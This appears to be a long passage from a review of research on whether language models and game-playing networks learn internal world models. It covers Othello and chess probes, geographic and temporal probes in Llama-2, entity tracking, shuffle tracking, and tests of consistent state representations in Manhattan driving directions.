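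Other neurons link the board to the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2 percent of the patterns, or 90.6 percent by a looser standard. Some neurons seem to track only how far the game has gone, which helps because corner moves are impossible at the start. The researchers called their work an interim report and could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

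Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is E2 mine?", to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5 (counting from zero), trees at most four questions deep explained over 70 percent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent). The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, but fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

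They also tested single rules by picking a pattern that makes a move legal and switching off the neurons that should detect it. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what their trees predict, but much of the computation happens elsewhere in the network.

A network can have a world model even if it computes the board with "a bag of heuristics", though many people treat the two as opposites. In the corridor, the rule "reverse the last move" gives a legal move directly from the history, without computing a square. Most of the rules in Othello-GPT, however, help compute the board or use it as input. The trees that Singh and colleagues fitted take the contents of squares as input, and trees that used the network's own board, as read by probes, worked about as well.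 When they removed the directions that their probes used after layer 5 and trained new linear probes, accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, the same as random guessing. So at that point the network has one linear record of the board. The editing experiments show that its moves depend on such a record, which makes it a state representation even if the process that computes it is untidy.

A commenter on the LessWrong post goes further and argues that any fast parallel computation would look like this. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps consists of many simple checks, and nobody looking at one component would recognize addition. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs as a long series of local checks. If a short description can generate the whole list of rules, the list may be an algorithm carried out in parallel. This is a fair point, but nobody has yet found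 such a description for Othello-GPT. The misfiring rules also suggest that the network learned approximations whose errors happen to cancel out.

The objection is stronger as a warning about reliability. The network has separate neurons for trapping discs on different parts of the board, whereas a programmer would write the rule once. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network may make its rare illegal moves in unusual positions that its rules handle badly. If so, a nearly perfect score on typical games is weak evidence of how well the network would do when someone deliberately steers it into unusual positions.

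### Chess

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues tried a similar experiment with chess before the Othello work, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. This notation lets researchers test whether the network tracks the board without using a probe. Given the moves so far followed by "f1", the network predicts where the piece on f1 will go. If that piece is a bishop and the network predicts g1, it has lost track of which piece is on f1, because bishops move only diagonally.

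They also inserted letters for the pieces into some of the training moves, so that they could end a prompt with N to ask where a knight stands. After training on 200,000 games, the network always named a square from which the requested piece could legally move, even 51 to 100 moves into games it had not seen. Smaller training sets were not enough to achieve this. Networks with only approximate access to the earlier moves did markedly worse, although in chess the current position contains nearly everything that matters for the next move. This suggests that the network recomputes the position from the whole history each time, as Othello-GPT does.

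Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined the activations of two networks, with 25 and 50 million weights, that he trained on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that its 140,000 training games were too few. Each token in the chess data was a single character of the game record. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

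Karvonen's linear probes classified each square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either color. They were right 99.6 percent of the time on the larger network and 74.7 percent on an untrained one. He trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, so p is constant for each probe, which avoids the problem with p and m.

To test whether the network used this board, he found a piece it was about to move and subtracted that piece from the network's activations. Without the edit, only 41 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92 percent for the larger network. Part of the gain might come merely from stopping the network from moving that piece. But only 85.4 percent of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 percent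 were legal only because the piece was gone, such as moves by another piece to its square. That would be hard to explain if the network did not use the board to choose its moves. The edits also blurred the network's representation of some other pieces, which may explain why they sometimes failed.

The networks had also learned something about the players' skill. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. Karvonen then took the difference between the average activations for strong and weak play and added it to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The network had been trained to predict games rather than win them, so a plausible explanation is that it inferred from the random moves that the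 players were weak and predicted weak moves to match.

### Steering chess networks into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for positions where such networks fail. They call a network sound if it never chooses an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million weights each on various collections of random, human and engine games. The networks trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games.

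They then had each network play 1,000 games as Black, each starting from a different opening in the training data, against opponents that made only legal moves. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and played the move that led the network to put the most probability on a single illegal reply. Another opponent played the moves that made a board probe least accurate, a third played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability, and a fourth played at random. The table gives the percentage of games in which networks with ordinary next-token training made an illegal move.

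| Opponent's method | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | Same human-game network, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own favorite move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Move that most misleads the probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Search for illegal replies | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The network trained on human games looked fairly robust at first, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves kept leading to familiar positions. When they started it from positions reached by random play, the search succeeded far more often.

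These rates are per game, so they look worse than rates per move would. A network that makes one illegal move in every 500 has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of making at least one over 100 moves, even if nobody is trying to cause errors. But 97 percent is far too high to be explained by chance errors at that rate. The network evidently handles many positions badly, and an opponent who can see its probabilities can easily find them.

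Many of the networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game ran longer than any in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board, which would not depend on the length of the game. But networks of this design learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for places beyond the longest game. That may be enough to explain the failures.

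The paper's most surprising claim is that the probed board plays no causal role in most of the networks. Misleading the probe was a poor way to cause illegal moves, and training a network to report the board alongside its moves barely improved its soundness. The direction of change in the last layer's activations that would most improve the probe's reading was almost unrelated to the one that would most improve the next-token prediction. When the opponent that targeted the probe did cause an illegal move by one of the networks with the most training data, that move was legal on the probed board in only 2 to 19 percent of cases.

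Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Karvonen's. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and around layer 12 of 16 in the larger, and he edited the board as well as reading it. Hazineh and colleagues had already found that edits to Othello-GPT's last layers did nothing, even though the middle layers used the board. A chess network could likewise use its board in the middle layers and retain a copy of it at the end. Balogh and Jelasity's tests show that the network makes little use of this last copy. To show that it doesn't use a board at all, they would have to edit the middle layers too.

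The choice of layer does not explain the networks' illegal moves. A network can have a representation of the board that affects its moves without having learned all the rules of chess. Such a representation also does not settle whether the network treats different move sequences that reach the same position alike.

### What carries over to general language models

Nearly all of these networks are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, and researchers trained each one on a single game. Every token in the training data was a move, and the moves fully determined the board, so tracking the board was one of the best ways for a network to reduce its error. The networks had up to 20 million games to learn from. A general language model is trained on text about many subjects, and the next word rarely depends on the exact position of 32 chess pieces. Yuan and Søgaard used language models with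 about seven billion weights, but only after training them on Othello.

Two papers on chess networks do not test whether learning to predict moves leads a network to track the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to output the full position after every move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) found signs that a chess engine's network represents future moves, but that network receives the board as input.

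The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a state representation that the network uses, even when the training data never include the state, but not how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text. *ChessArena* (2025) tested general language models at blindfold chess, tracking the position from the moves alone, and most had trouble reconstructing the board. Among the models that reason in writing before they answer, only OpenAI's o3 did satisfactorily. Those models are now more than a year old. The test also covered only their written output, so it could not detect a board that a model represented in its activations but failed to write down.

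## Places, dates and changing situations in models trained on text

Probes can also read information about the world from models trained on ordinary text. Researchers have looked for both fixed facts, such as the location of Paris, and facts that change as a text proceeds, such as whether a key is still in a chest after a character takes it out. Only a record of changing facts resembles Othello-GPT's representation of the board, because a stored map of cities doesn't describe the current situation. Neither the map nor an up-to-date record predicts what an action would do.

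### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for fixed facts in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They compiled three lists of places and three of people, works and events with known dates. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date from the activations at the last token of each name. The table gives R² on names left out of the probes' training, using activations from a layer 60 percent of the way through the network.

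| List | Example | Names | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Caspian Sea | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | Fenway Park | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Borden Avenue Bridge | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | Cleopatra | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | Stephen King's *It* | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
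| *New York Times* headlines, by date | A report on pilgrims in Mecca | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The 13-billion-weight model fell between the other two on every list. In all three models, the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a later peak in models tuned to answer questions about coordinates, with the probe's error lowest near the final layer in most settings. This makes sense if that layer has to produce the coordinates.

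Asking Llama-2 for a place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference to the probe's score. The model apparently retrieves the location whenever it processes the name, even without being asked. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score.

To test whether the network represents only which country a place is in, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. The largest model's proximity error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 (random guessing gives 0.5). The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction on the map but in the wrong spot. When they left out a borough of New York, the error was 0.43, close to chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call the results for places weak evidence, since a network that represented regions larger than countries could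 also produce them.

### How much of the map comes from word associations

A more basic objection is that word co-occurrence alone carries some geographic information, since texts about Lyon and Marseille, for example, share many words. To measure how much, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, but used static word vectors instead of activations. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, so no network processed the name.

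Averaging gives "Paris" the same vector whether it means the city in France or the one in Texas, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The table covers the places and people that have one of these vectors.

| What the probe read | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
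| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates. Some of this comes from words associated with particular regions. The vectors for eastern place names are close to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western place names are close to those for American universities such as Purdue.

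R² is a poor measure of how good a map is, though. Barenholtz shows that someone who knew only each place's country could score at least 0.96, better than any of the models, by always guessing the average position of places in that country. Within countries, the latitudes the probe read from Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. No probe could put historical figures from the same century in order. So the original probes mostly measured the right country and century, which word associations can plausibly supply.

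Some of Barenholtz's results favor the language models. Pythia has about the same R² as the article vectors but half the median error, so its predictions are usually much closer, and a few very large errors must account for its modest R². When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that linearly predicted a place's country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries was about 0.55. The activations therefore contain more local geography than the original probe picked up, presumably because a probe for the whole world reduces its error most by getting the countries right. Subtracting what static vectors could predict lowered this correlation only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. The comparison also gives the article vectors an advantage, because each is already matched to a specific place, while Llama-2 has to infer from the name which Paris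 is meant.

The strongest evidence against a literal map came from testing probes on whole continents left out of their training. Every probe did worse than a constant guess at the average of the missing coordinates. With the Americas left out, the Llama-2 probe's median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees. If the activations had a single east–west axis, a probe trained on the other continents should have been able to extend it. The failure suggests that the model has information about regions and their surroundings, and that the probe learns from its labels how to arrange the continents. Results for dates were slightly better when a block of death years was left out, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and negative values for all the static vectors.

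### Why word counts contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that maps and timelines should appear in word vectors under a simple assumption. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j appear near each other. Word vectors summarize a table whose entries are approximately

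M(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

An entry is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Now take the twelve months, and suppose that M depends only on how far apart two months are. January and March then have the same entry as June and August. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are waves. The strongest wave that varies over the year completes one cycle in twelve months, so the vector for month m begins

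(a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12), …)

where a is the strength of the wave. These two numbers put the months on a circle in calendar order. Later entries have the same form with two cycles per year, three cycles, and so on. Years of history do not wrap around, so they form an open curve instead. Places give slow waves across the map, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate latitude or longitude, which is why a linear probe can read them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

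The shapes are surprisingly robust. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted the table's data on how often months appear together. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with each month were enough to restore the order.

People write about nearby places together, so word counts contain a map, and a network that learns the counts learns real geography. But Gurnee and Tegmark presented their probes as evidence that Llama-2 had learned more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", and a map that can be derived from such statistics cannot show that. Barenholtz claims only that successful probes of this kind leave open whether language models have world models. The largest model in that comparison had 7 billion weights, so the gap may be wider for the models behind current chatbots.

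### Whether models use the encoded places and dates

Experiments on static vectors can't show whether a language model uses the information a probe reads from it. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by looking for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", and found that fixing one such neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a neuron sensitive to place worsened predictions most where a Wikipedia article was about to give a town's climate class. Switching off another worsened them most where the next word was "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the tallest active volcanoes there. So Llama-2 uses some of this information, but predicting a climate class or a continent requires only a coarse location.

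Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the encoded locations of cities in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each prompt named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". They changed the city's activations at the twelfth layer in small steps along the gradient of a coordinate probe, much as in the first Othello experiments. The model's accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points when they moved the encoded location closer to the true one, and fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, when they moved it away.

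They attribute the difference to the model already being near its best. That is plausible, but the collapse is weak evidence, because moving 80 steps away from the truth may produce activations that no real city would. A better test is to move a city to a specific wrong place. They gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier trained to read the country from the last layer. The scores of South American countries rose and those of Asian countries fell, but not by enough to change the answer. The model probably identifies Tokyo's country mostly from the city's direct association with Japan and only slightly from its location.

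Models can also represent positions described in the prompt. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. In a low-dimensional projection of the activations, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave nearly the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.99 in the two-dimensional analysis and 0.88 in the three-dimensional one. In the full space of activations it was only about 0.4, so the neat geometry describes a small part of what the model represents.

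They then added one of these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. Its answer matched the added direction in 100 out of 100 cases for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". These edits clearly affect the answer, but they may only make the word "above" more likely without moving anything in an internal scene. A stronger test would use a question whose answer depends on the new position but doesn't name it, such as which object would get wet if the cup leaked. Tehenan and colleagues note that they did not study movement, so each sentence described a static scene.

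### Situations that change as the text proceeds

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied whether BART and T5, two early language models, keep track of changing situations. The researchers trained the models further on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a computer-generated adventure game with rooms, chests and keys. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is now empty, even though this isn't written in the transcript.

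Their probe classified statements such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or unknown, using the activations for the objects in each statement. The table gives the share of objects, or pairs of objects, for which the probe got every fact right, and the share of situations in which it got every fact right.

| | Objects, TextWorld | Whole situation, TextWorld | Objects, Alchemy | Whole situation, Alchemy |
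|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 96.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| T5 without training on these texts | 94.3% | 38.9% | 74.1% | 4.3% |
| Best network trained only on these texts | 81.2% | 14.4% | 62.8% | 1.5% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 74.1% | 9.7% | 62.7% | 0.0% |

Most of the ability evidently came from the earlier training on general text. The record was far from complete, especially for the beakers, where the probe did only 13 points better than someone who ignored every instruction. But when Li, Nye and Andreas edited the encoded facts directly, the text the models then generated changed in predictable ways, so the models used at least part of the record.

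These results are hard to extend to the models behind chatbots, which process text from left to right. In Alchemy, the probe read a beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that gave its *initial* contents. This is possible because BART and T5 first process the whole input at once, so the activations for an early word can reflect a later instruction. In a chatbot's model, the activations for "the first beaker has 2 green" cannot change when a later instruction empties the beaker, so any updated record must be in the activations for later words.

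### Objects in boxes

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster created the standard test of this ability for chatbot-style models in 2023. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations on them, and the model has to state what is in a box. Suppose Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, and Box 2 a clock and a jar. The operations are to put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple to Box 1. The correct answer for Box 1 is then the peach, the watch and the apple. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reused the test and scored boxes separately by how many operations affected them, because a model can answer for an untouched box by copying its contents from the first sentence.

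Kim and Schuster tested models that included GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5. Only those with additional training on computer code tracked the boxes reliably, according to *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024). This suggested that models learn to track things from programs, in which variables often change value. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) raises the possibility that code helps mainly because the boxes task resembles a program. In its test, based on natural stories, models with under a billion weights tracked people and things better than human readers did. People made many mistakes too, so an imperfect score does not show that a model has no record of the situation.

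The boxes also provide the best evidence about how left-to-right models get their answers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained several kinds of probe on CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. They read the activations at the last word of "Box 1 contains the", just before the model answers. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time on objects mentioned in the text, against about 12 percent by chance. Probes trained only to determine whether each object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Probes on the phrases describing the operations did not find an updated record of the affected boxes either.

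So the model seems to gather the relevant facts from across the text only after the question names a box, rather than keeping a running record of what each box contains. If it then worked through the operations one at a time in successive layers, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no sign of those contents there, and concluded that the model handles the operations in parallel.

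Researchers already understood part of the mechanism from studies of "binding", or how a model connects an object to its box when nothing changes. These studies, including work by Feng and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, found that models tag things by their order of mention and later use the tag to look them up. Tang and colleagues found that adding an object works in a similar way. Some attention heads connect the object to its box, others pass its place in the order to the end of the question, and a final group uses that place to find the object's name and make that name more likely as the next word.

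The model handles removal differently, and less well. It attaches a tag to the removed object that makes the object's name less likely, whichever box the question is about. This heuristic gives the right answer in simple cases, but it would probably fail if a text removed a jar from one box while another box still held a jar. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, found them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by canceling the tag.

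These results complicate the idea of a state representation. In the corridor example, the equivalent would be a network that kept only the list of moves and counted them when asked for the square. It could answer perfectly, but a probe on its activations at the latest move, before the question, would not find the square. A model can therefore answer well without keeping a running inventory, but planning is harder without one, because a planner needs the whole situation available before it knows which part will matter. The finding comes from models that are old by current standards, although Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

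### Two ways to track a shuffle

The boxes test lets a model look up objects by name. A harder test uses moves that refer only to positions, as in a shell game, so the effect of each move depends on all the moves before it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a million 100-move shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every move.

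Take three objects in the order ABC, and alternate between swapping the first two and swapping the last two:

1. Swap the first two: BAC.
2. Swap the last two: BCA.
3. Swap the first two: CBA.
4. Swap the last two: CAB.

A person would follow the shuffle one move at a time. A transformer that did the same in its activations would need about one layer per move, and the researchers found no evidence that any of their models worked this way. Each model learned one of two other methods.

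The *associative* method combines neighboring moves before applying them to anything. The first layer works out the joint effect of moves 1 and 2, which is to send the first object to the back, so XYZ becomes YZX. At the same time, it works out the joint effect of moves 3 and 4, which happens to be the same. The second layer combines these two results, so XYZ becomes ZXY. Applied to ABC, this gives CAB. Two layers handle four moves, and each further layer doubles that number, so a hundred moves take seven layers.

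The *parity-associative* method first narrows the possible orders by checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An even number can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, while an odd number leads to one of the other three orders. The network can attend to all the moves at once, so counting the swaps takes only a few layers however long the shuffle is. Here the count is four, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB. The network then picks one of these by combining moves in pairs, roughly as in the associative method.

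Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the two methods with probes and activation patching. In the associative models, a probe could read the order after a long shuffle only in later layers, and patching showed that deeper layers depended on fewer and fewer earlier positions. In the parity-associative models, a probe could read whether the number of swaps was odd or even well before it could read the order. The same model could learn either method, depending on the sequence in which it saw the training examples. Both methods worked almost perfectly on shuffles up to roughly the length used in training, then failed abruptly on longer ones. The purely associative models generally stayed accurate on longer shuffles than the parity-associative models did.

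In the associative method, the network's middle layers hold what a stretch of moves would do to *any* starting order, not the order of the objects at any moment. This is closer to a transition model than to a record of the current order. But the network computes it only for moves already in its input, and the experiment gave it no actions to choose between. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues saw no sign of step-by-step tracking in their models and suspect that the names in the text make it unnecessary.

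### What a fixed number of layers can and cannot do

The number of layers matters because each layer can build on the previous one, while everything within a layer happens at once. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only perform computations in a class called TC⁰, where the number of sequential steps does not grow with the length of the input. Tracking three objects through a shuffle is in TC⁰, but tracking five is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a shuffle of five objects. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally assume, then no transformer of this kind can track five objects through arbitrarily long shuffles.

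The limit is less severe for language models than it sounds, because the depth required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Twenty layers of pairwise combination would cover about a million moves. The networks in the experiment failed far sooner, soon after their shuffles became longer than those in training. In practice, what a network learns limits it more than its depth does. Similarly, a fixed number of layers is enough for three objects, yet the trained networks still used pairwise combination, with or without the parity shortcut.

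Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the written text. For the shuffle above, the model would write BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB, reading each order back as input so that each pass only has to apply one swap. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical studies that reach this conclusion. A test of a model's activations alone can therefore underestimate what the model can track when it reasons in writing. People can also read the tracked state from the text without a probe, provided that the model relies on what it writes.

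### Structures that the prompt defines

A model may encode a structure from its prompt and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid. The model saw only a long list of words produced by a random walk, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. In other versions, the words formed a line of 16 or 25, and the model saw pairs of neighbors.

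As the list grew, the activations for the words came to match the layout of the grid, with neighboring words close together and distant words far apart. This happened in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights. Neighbors on the grid appear next to each other in the prompt, so this map may come from co-occurrence within the prompt, much as the map of cities may come from co-occurrence in the training data.

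Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the layout. In the simplest task, the models had to name a word that could come next in the walk. They did this well when they continued the list directly, but poorly when the list was in a user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. The layout was equally clear in the activations in both cases, so the models' difficulty was in using it.

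Another task gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores were about 40 percent, on the smaller grid, and most were much lower. When the researchers listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, some of the models scored above 75 percent, so those models could learn the rule from examples but had trouble applying it to a layout they had to infer. When the words appeared again in the examples, their activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk, which may help explain the failure.

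The researchers gave the same task to four models that reason in writing before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Several did much better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt listed the coordinates, and when asked, they usually recognized that a walk came from a grid of the right size. Telling the models the grid's size helped, but none reached a perfect score.

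Written reasoning did not consistently help, either. Reducing it usually hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but turning it off sometimes made Flash much better. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on the layout in its activations, which may have been more accurate than its written attempts to reconstruct the grid. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The results on the open models are more informative about world models in the weaker sense, because the researchers could detect the layout in the activations and observe the model failing to use it.

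## Whether the encoded state forms one consistent model

A network can encode a state well enough to choose legal moves and still respond differently to two histories that lead to the same state. A consistent network responds the same way to two histories if they lead to the same state, and differently if they don't. In the corridor, R and RRL both lead to square 2, so a consistent network would allow the same continuations after both. The evidence in most of the experiments so far is legal moves and accurate probes, which do not guarantee consistency.

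### How a network that ignores the board can look accurate

The usual test of a game-playing network is whether its top-ranked next move is legal. This test can't distinguish the corridor's three middle squares. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example based on Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a seven-column grid until it is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room.

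A program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 goes wrong only when a column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 percent, of states. The program would look nearly perfect on the usual test without any information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has completely recovered the rules if, after every possible history, it gives positive probability to all the legal moves and no others. But near-perfect accuracy does not mean that a network has nearly recovered them. They show two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal moves and take at least four more moves to tell apart. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards and so do not distinguish them.

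### Compression and distinction

The solution is to look at longer continuations. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the relevant theorem in the late 1950s, for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one but not the other, assuming we have merged any states with identical legal continuations. In the corridor, LL is legal from square 3 but not from square 2. Since the first L is legal from both, LL is on what Vafa and colleagues call the boundary between the two squares, which is the set of continuations that distinguish them only at the last move.

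They compare the true boundary with the one implied by the network's probabilities. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1 percent.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the same continuations should be valid after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first history and check whether the network also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all 30 and 0 if it rejects any. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

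The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Let B be the true boundary between the states and B′ the boundary implied by the network. Then

recall = share of B that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

precision = share of B′ that is legal after the first history and illegal after the second

The program that always answers 1/7 shows why both tests are necessary. It treats all histories alike, so its compression precision is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

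### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to give driving directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as N or SW. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. A second learned from 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

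The first network seemed to model the city well, since 97 percent of its routes between new pairs of origins and destinations were the shortest possible. The table compares the usual tests with the new ones.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
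| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks almost always chose a legal move, and a linear probe could usually read the taxi's location. But in about nine cases out of ten, the shortest-route network accepted different continuations depending on how the taxi had reached the same intersection.

To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers added detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

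| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The drop from 99 to 69 percent indicates that the network seldom recovered from even one detour, whereas a driver with a map would find a new route. A shortest route in the training data has about 40 moves, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes would have any detour, and nearly a third failed.

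However, the network's training data contained no wrong turns. A route with a detour is usually not a shortest route, so the history itself was unlike the training data. Distinction recall is also a harsh measure for this network, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that wastes time, and the test would count this as a failure to accept a legal continuation. Compression is a fairer test, because the best route depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. But the histories in that test came from random walks, which are also unlike the training data.

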